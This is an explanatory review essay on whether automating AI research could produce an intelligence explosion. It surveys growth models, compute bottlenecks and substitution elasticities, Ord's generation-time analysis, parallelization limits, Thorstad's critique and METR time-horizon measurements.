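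Others expect AI to be able to do the remaining tasks soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It says systems that design their own successors aren't inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. But if AI can do only half the tasks, hundreds of thousands of AI workers would be hardly more useful than tens of thousands.

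Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives a better reason to expect rapid automation. It argues that software research involves a narrower range of tasks than designing or manufacturing chips. The research all happens on computers, and the experts already work at the companies that train the models, so these companies can collect examples of almost any task that AI still does badly. The argument is convincing for tasks that people do often and can assess quickly. It is weaker for research taste, because a company makes few choices of research direction and may need months to learn whether each one was right.

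Research could speed up a great deal even if AI never learned to do some tasks, as long as those tasks were a small enough share of the work. The table applies the ceiling formula to such tasks.

| Share of tasks that always need people | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | 11 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 |
| 3% | 150 | 1,100 |

If research taste and judgement make up 30% of the work, they would keep any speed-up modest. At 3%, they would rule out a singularity but still allow decades of research in a year, if AI labour was plentiful and nothing else limited progress. Better data on the remaining tasks would help narrow down the share. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals.

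## Computing power as a bottleneck and as a second feedback loop

An AI company that no longer needed people for research would still need computing hardware to test its ideas, and it couldn't expand that hardware quickly. Compute may therefore be the remaining bottleneck in the short run. In the longer run, AI could help design, manufacture and pay for more chips, which would add further feedback loops to AI progress.

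### Three uses of compute

Research compute has three main uses: running AI researchers, running experiments and training the final model. A chip can do only one of these at a time, so a company that adds AI researchers has fewer chips left for testing their ideas.

Experiments have had the largest share of research compute. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and the OLMo 3 family of models. They found no data on how much of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems as researchers, but the amount seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

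Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (early 2025) argues that experiments are the real constraint. If so, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best people isn't worth running, because its chips would be more useful for experiments. The article quotes a researcher who works on Google DeepMind's Gemini models and guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme perhaps five times as fast. If that relationship holds at every scale, compute accounts for about 70% of research effort, close to the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

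One researcher's guess is weak evidence, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the company now finds AI labour worth the computing power it uses. An AI system that writes code for experiments can be useful without having better ideas than people. The AI workforce could also be very large without using most of the hardware, since a tenth of the compute behind the earlier estimate of 20 million AI researchers would still run two million.

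### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can make up for a lack of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. In response, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have bought far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have changed the mix very little. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

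In the first of two models, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58. When prices changed, companies shifted toward compute by much more than was needed to keep their budget shares constant, so the two look like good substitutes.

The second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These are test runs at the scale of the biggest current model, or at some fixed fraction of it. If the price of compute halves while the compute needed for the biggest model grows tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much.

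Both models are meant to explain why companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. In the first model, companies were taking advantage of compute having become cheap, while in the second they were paying more for it because they couldn't do without it. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

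| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. But changing how they calculate compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

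The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the size of the ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both estimates. The second model is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

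The difference between the two models is crucial for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace compute, and the usual condition applies: returns to research, r, must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by researchers' share of research effort must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise above a ceiling, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

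### Getting more out of each experiment

The ceiling can be high enough for a great deal of progress before compute stops the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve with today's compute and unlimited AI labour. The middle column below uses its assumption that compute and researchers matter equally. The last column uses the same formula but gives compute a weight of two-thirds.

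| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of one-half | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is about 0.7. If σ were the same in AI research, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today without more chips. Forethought thinks a limit below ten times is implausible. Most estimates of σ come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour thousands of times. Over longer periods, companies also find ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. This can take people decades, but AIs doing research might reorganise their work in weeks.

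Better researchers can also learn more from the same compute by designing more informative experiments, stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top researcher instead of its median one.

More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest model more capable, so the number of experiments that can be run at that model's scale stays the same. Forethought responds that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. It argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were essential.

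This is a good argument against a σ near zero but a weaker one against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade and could have made up for the missing experiments. Much depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models, which Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies as a central question in the debate.

Forethought's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1, and it considers the difference within this range small early in an explosion. With equal weights and 1,000 times as much research labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1, already a threefold gap. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 20 and 316.

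### Improvements that work only at scale

Even if researchers could test everything on small models, they might still need larger final training runs, because some improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 calculations, roughly the scale of a modern model, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

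Some of the progress that looks like steady invention may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger. That progress would stop if training compute stopped growing, and it makes ordinary estimates of r too high.

The experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, though, so the last five factors of ten are extrapolation. Better training data may also explain much of the progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than ideas that need scale. AI researchers could perhaps produce better data without larger training runs.

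The article and Forethought's note make fairly similar forecasts, although the article leans toward strong compute bottlenecks and the note is meant to answer that objection. The article gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a similar increase in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware.

### Chips, factories and revenue

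The analysis so far assumes fixed hardware, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Steady growth of this kind can make software progress very fast without making it hyperbolic. If AI does all the research and r is below 1, software efficiency in Jones's equation settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the continuous growth rate of compute. At r = 0.5, efficiency also grows 3.3-fold a year, and at r = 0.8, it grows about 120-fold a year. Growing compute can make this growth hyperbolic only if compute itself grows at a faster rate as AI improves.

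One way this could happen is for AI to do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. Better chips would then run more AI researchers, who would design still better chips.

Another way is through chip production. Robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips would help design better robots.

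Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration on its own. The delays in the table come from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| Loop | Estimate of r | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly higher | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
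| Chip technology | about 4 | months to adapt factories, then up to a year to replace the stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | years to build new factories | 80% |

Forethought reached the value of 4 for chip technology through several rough adjustments. Past data give about 5 for all research inputs, and counting only researchers' work lowers this to 3. Forethought then doubles it to 6, because better chips make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first.

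Production gets the highest chance of acceleration because its returns diminish least. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, as long as they don't run short of materials, and any improvement in robot design pushes r above 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops.

These figures assume that AI has already taken over the relevant work and that regulation doesn't get in the way. Production is the loop most likely to accelerate once running, but it is probably also the last to start, because it needs advanced robots and covers the widest range of jobs. Chip research may also be hard to automate, because much of its knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and its experiments are physical. According to Inference Magazine, the number of experiments that laboratories can run will probably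 limit progress there, however many AI researchers are available.

The different delays could produce an uneven growth curve. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, software improves explosively by about 1,000-fold and then slows, and growth takes off again only once new chips and factories arrive. An observer during the slowdown might wrongly conclude that the acceleration was over. The slower loops would also spread power more widely. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably an American company, whereas further progress in chips would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

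More capable AI also earns companies more revenue, which they spend on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is clearly already happening within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors, so the loop depends largely on expected revenue.

This investment loop could sustain acceleration even without better algorithms if a 1% increase in both compute and data raised revenue by more than 1%. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't. Training compute has grown four- to five-fold a year. If revenue triples when compute grows 4.5-fold, each 1% increase in compute comes with about 0.73% more revenue, and some of that increase is due to better software. The calculation is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods.

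The effect on the wider economy has been much smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. If economic growth doesn't pick up, AI companies will eventually run out of money to spend. If AI spending started at 1% of world output and tripled every year while output grew 3%, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Local opposition could slow the loop sooner. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

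### When research fields speed one another up

A loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can still do so in combination with others. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Growth also provides more resources for research.

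To find out whether the whole network accelerates, they build a table of numbers, or matrix, called M. Each entry shows the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when the technology of another sector, or of the same one, improves by 1%. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, growth accelerates if

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Roughly, there is a mix of improvements across the sectors that speeds up progress in all of them in the same proportions. The eigenvalue measures how large the rise in speed is compared with the improvements that caused it. If the rise in speed is proportionally larger, growth rates go up. With only one technology, the matrix has a single entry, the growth exponent p, and the condition becomes the familiar p > 1.

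Two sectors are enough to show why this matters. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, and its labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If σ is 1, the condition becomes

r(software) + f × r(chips) > 1

If AI does all the chip research too, f is 1 and the two returns add up, which is how Forethought combines its loops. If r is 0.9 for software and 4 for chips, progress from software alone would slow down. Automating 5% of chip research would raise the total to 0.9 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.1, enough for hyperbolic growth.

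In the four economists' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The feedback loop doesn't have to be very strong for this to happen so soon, because software already improves quickly. If software efficiency initially triples each year, the formula t* = 1/(εg) gives six years when ε is only 0.15.

The condition determines the long-run outcome only if the matrix entries stay constant as technology improves. This assumes that σ is 1, so no scarce input ever puts an absolute limit on progress. At σ = 1, a million-fold increase in AI labour would double research effort in one of the other sectors, where AI does 5% of the tasks, and further increases would keep adding more. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise that sector's research effort by only about 5%, because people would still have to do the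 other 95% of the tasks. The small contribution that pushed the total above 1 would then shrink towards zero as AI labour grew.

Critics who expect strong bottlenecks can therefore accept the mathematics of the network, including that the loops reinforce one another, and argue that the entries will shrink as experiments, training compute or human work become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, allow for this possibility in their models. They also expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop, and leave them out of their numerical estimate. Including them would require five more elasticities, among them the effect of AI capability on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence.

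## Cycle time, parallel work and ceilings

In the smooth growth equations, every improvement speeds up research the moment it exists, any number of AI researchers can work at once, and there is always more to improve. Real research involves waiting and steps that depend on earlier ones, and it eventually reaches limits. These constraints can rule out a singularity even when the returns to research are high, though growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast.

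### Each turn of the loop takes time

Ord models the feedback loop as a series of steps. An AI system helps to build a better one, which speeds up research only once it is finished. If Aₙ is capability after n turns of the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(A) is the gain from one turn. Suppose A starts at 1, the gain is A², and a turn takes two years. The matching smooth equation, dA/dt = A²/2, gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity after two years. In the stepwise model, A is only 2 by then, and it reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 at two-year intervals after that. This is double-exponential growth. As long as turns have a fixed length, no formula for the gain can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

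So a singularity requires the generation time, the length of a turn, to get shorter. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many turns there are.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple example that meets both conditions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, credits him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and from then on AI systems running on those computers do the research behind the next doubling. Because they now work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

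The table compares Solomonoff's loop with three variations. All four start at 1, and the first turn always takes two years.

| Year | Fixed turns, A doubles | Fixed turns, A gains A² | Each turn half as long, A doubles | Same, but turns never shorter than three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | no finite value | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 42 | no finite value | 8,192 |
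| 8 | 16 | 1,806 | no finite value | 2.1 million |
| 12 | 64 | 10^13 | no finite value | 1.4 × 10^11 |

If each cycle must take at least three months, growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year, and there is no singularity. By year 12, the loop with two-year cycles and growing gains has overtaken this exponential growth.

That loop also shows why doubling times can mislead. Between years 6 and 8, A doubles about every 4.4 months on average, and over the next two years about every 2.2 months. The doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity, because each turn of the loop still takes two years. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning after it.

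The theorem gives little information about how soon a loop becomes dangerous. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The turns shrink slightly too slowly for a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years. In another, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 years, but halfway through that time A has reached only about 70.

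### Training runs and other delays

Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI range from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, in seconds. Better training methods take months to yield gains. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

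Training time is therefore the most important delay in a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson argue that it would probably slow an explosion without preventing one, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make a model with ten times as much effective compute and still cut a two-month run to 20 days. The length of a run is also partly a business decision, and a company whose models went out of date within weeks would have good reason to choose shorter runs. Developers can also improve an existing model through better scaffolds, better prompts and short bouts of fine-tuning, without training a new one.

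Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the delay from retraining. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles (ε = 0.2). With retraining, training runs also have to become twice as fast, which takes a sixth doubling and lowers ε to about 0.17. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

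The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. The next table shows the number of months from full automation to the singularity in the note's spreadsheet model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
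| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With today's training runs of about three months, an explosion that would otherwise take five months takes 16 months. Governments would still have little time to respond.

Two assumptions make these estimates optimistic about speed. The note assumes that a run using half the compute can finish in half the time, and acknowledges that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. It also lets training times shrink toward zero, which Ord's theorem shows is necessary for a singularity. Ord expects them to reach some minimum. However, researchers keep improving software while a model trains, and short loops can continue between long ones, so no single generation time describes the whole process.

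### The path Ord expects

If every turn multiplies A by the same factor, the growth rate depends only on how long a turn takes. Ord uses this to sketch what he considers a plausible path for an intelligence explosion.

Suppose human researchers double A once a year, so growth is exponential. AI then begins to take over the research. The first doubling still takes twelve months, but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so growth becomes superexponential. After eleven doublings, which take about 4.6 years, A has risen 2,048-fold, compared with 24-fold at the human pace. If the doubling time kept shrinking like this, A would reach infinity at the end of year five.

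But if a turn can't take less than a month, growth becomes exponential again, at 4,096-fold a year, and A is about 65,000 times its starting level at the end of year five. Growth continues at that pace until A nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is around a billion times the starting level, the gains shrink noticeably during year six or seven, and the curve flattens.

A hyperbola would fit the first four and a half years of this path very well but would not fit the rest at all. Ord notes that the change would probably be more gradual than in the example, because generation times would fall more slowly as they approached their minimum. The path also depends on a constant percentage gain per generation. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would remain superexponential even at a fixed generation time.

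Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no limit on how fast progress can get as the workforce grows. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a billion times as many make progress about 250,000 times as fast.

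In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, considers this implausible. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people test ideas at the same time.

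He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. They include anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. At any moment, the available technology limits how many researchers can work productively, and adding researchers beyond that limit achieves nothing.

After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. The table applies Trammell's three cases to Jones's equation. It assumes λ = 0.6, β = 0.3, fixed compute and a first doubling that takes six months. The number of AI researchers doubles each time software efficiency doubles.

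| How fast the limit rises | Rise in the limit per doubling of efficiency | Efficiency after 2 years | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of researchers | 100% or more | 103 | 2.7 years |
| More slowly, but more than enough to offset harder ideas | 68% | 29 | 5.1 years |
| Just enough to offset harder ideas | 41% | 16 | never |

If the limit rises even more slowly than in the last row, progress slows down.

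Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. Past data therefore contain little information about the limit. An r above 1 no longer guarantees a software explosion on fixed hardware, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

The number of researchers could also grow far more than it has in the past. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. Going from 50 researchers to a million would be a 20,000-fold increase, compared with the 18-fold rise in chip research.

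Davidson and Houlden nevertheless treat diminishing returns to parallel work as one of the less important parameters in their simulations. They assume that full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up might well be possible with current ways of organising research. The limit on parallel work seems more likely to matter later, when the AI workforce has doubled many more times.

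### Sequential steps and coordination

Trammell identifies two obstacles to doing AI research in parallel. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until earlier ones finish. During training, for instance, each adjustment to a model builds on the previous one. Extra chips allow more training runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires better technology, such as faster chips.

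Trying every possible model at once isn't an option either. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, a memory that held them all would be so big that a light beam sent out at the Big Bang would still have crossed only a minute fraction of it.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, similarly argues that extra funding helps most when a project has several promising approaches to try at once and can test them quickly. It helps much less when one problem has to be solved before work on the next can start.

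The other obstacle is coordination. A million researchers need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and decide which projects to drop. AI researchers should be better at some of this than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and view of the project, can share code and experimental records without years of training, and presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from these advantages, but the limit would still be finite, and raising it further would take more research.

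Experience with automated research suggests that coordination quickly becomes a problem. *Agon* (2026) describes a system designed to run many AI research projects at once, each with its own cycle of proposals, experiments and criticism. According to the paper, the main difficulty at that scale is deciding which projects to advance, criticize or stop.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, though he expects that developers will eventually be able to make them more varied. Each AI system could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without increasing the number of systems to coordinate.

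Nobody has measured how much these limits matter for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time. If 1,000 agents achieve little more than 100, the extra agents are mostly duplicating work or getting in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much such software can raise the limit. Keeping the time short and fixed separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas over a long project.

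He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as the problem, the small-model training contest that led to Muon. METR (2026) credits AI agents with four of the recent improvements as of April. In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by agents, aiming to find the budget above which people become more cost-effective. It estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. This is close to Trammell's experiment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of working in parallel, because a bigger budget can pay for longer work as well as more agents.

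The speedrun would probably give too favourable a picture of frontier research. Its training runs are deliberately short, so it would test coordination well but show little about delays in a project whose main experiment takes three months.

### How high the ceiling is

Even with perfect coordination, AI would eventually run out of room to improve. The highest ceiling Ord considers is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system. The available energy and materials, silicon chips and neural networks all set lower ceilings. Even the best possible neural network, for example, may be far from the best possible use of a computer. An explosion could also stop well below all of these ceilings if AI systems became too large and complicated for their successors to improve.

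Training data may run short sooner. Genewein and colleagues think developers might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by having AI systems generate their own data through simulations and interaction with the real world. That should work best where a computer can check the results. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with automatic scoring, and that performance on other tasks might level off even with unlimited effective compute. Software efficiency could then rise enormously while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work. If AI research depended on that work, the feedback loop would stall.

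In the equations, a ceiling makes r fall as software improves, until further research produces no improvement at the limit. Progress begins to slow once r drops below 1, which could happen long before the limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. The first such AI systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show whether it is a factor of ten or a billion.

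### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth may not be fast enough for this. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model by Nick Bostrom, it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

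The argument rests partly on good ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. As with computer chips, these declines don't rule out an explosion, because r could still be above 1.

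According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's assumption that the intelligence of AI systems has doubled every 18 months, because he thinks hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. This objection is hard to assess without an agreed scale of intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Those ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

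Thorstad's strongest point is that rapid growth has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Thorstad cites projections that it will level off at around 11 billion, only about seven times the 1900 figure, rather than follow the 1960 hyperbola to infinity. Fast growth in AI today is similarly poor evidence that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude.

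However, the same example shows how much growth can come before a plateau. By Kremer's estimates, about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, so population has risen roughly 2,000-fold since then. Someone who knew in advance that it would level off could still have badly underestimated the change. It matters how far along such a curve AI is now, but we can't tell this from the curve's early shape.

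Thorstad's argument is therefore persuasive against confident predictions of godlike machines, but much less persuasive against a temporary explosion that fits several years of progress into one. He distinguishes the claim he attacks from weaker economic claims about accelerating growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and expect obstacles to bend any such curve into an S-shape. But AI has only just begun to automate its own research, and they don't know when those obstacles will take effect. They think that effective compute could grow another 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, and that current methods could equally well reach their limits by then.

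## Which curve fits the measurements of AI capability

It is hard to tell from measurements of AI capability whether progress is exponential, hyperbolic or already levelling off. The same progress can look like any of these depending on the scale used, and the best measurements available are noisy and cover only a few years.

### How the scale changes the curve

Progress in chess is linear in ratings but exponential in odds. On chess's Elo scale, each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every 2.4 years. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

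A change of scale can even create a singularity. Suppose an AI system makes five mistakes per 100 hours of work, and the number falls by one each year. The average time between mistakes rises from 20 hours to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and in the fifth year it becomes infinite. This is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, but the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of work. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that disappears on another scale. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. If it became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

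Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. The better of two models is still better on any scale that preserves their order. Ord shows that a singularity also keeps its date if the old and new measures grow without limit together, as any measure and its logarithm do. The singularity disappears if the new measure has a maximum, such as 100% of answers correct. But taking a logarithm can change whether growth is called "linear", "exponential" or "superexponential", and it can change the relative size of two improvements.

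The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses two Anthropic models to illustrate how the choice of unit affects the apparent size of an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. That increase is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined when measured in minutes, but it is only about 1.3 doublings.

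The essay argues that the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Someone with school mathematics might need weeks to answer an exam question that takes a doctoral student an hour, but few people would call the student a hundred times better at mathematics. On this view, an exponentially growing time horizon reflects fairly steady gains in ability. Hours are still the right unit for predicting when AI will be able to finish a month-long project.

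### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms. Its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from small single steps to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours, and a computer can score the results.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The participants don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the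 outsiders.

Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's curve passes through 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes and through 80% at 25 minutes, the latter according to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points give a β of about 0.8. The curve predicts success on about 94% of attempts at five-minute tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

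These percentages are averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Readings up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days if measured from 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the release, puts the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months.

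The test soon became too easy to measure new models precisely. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite contained few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were only estimates. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

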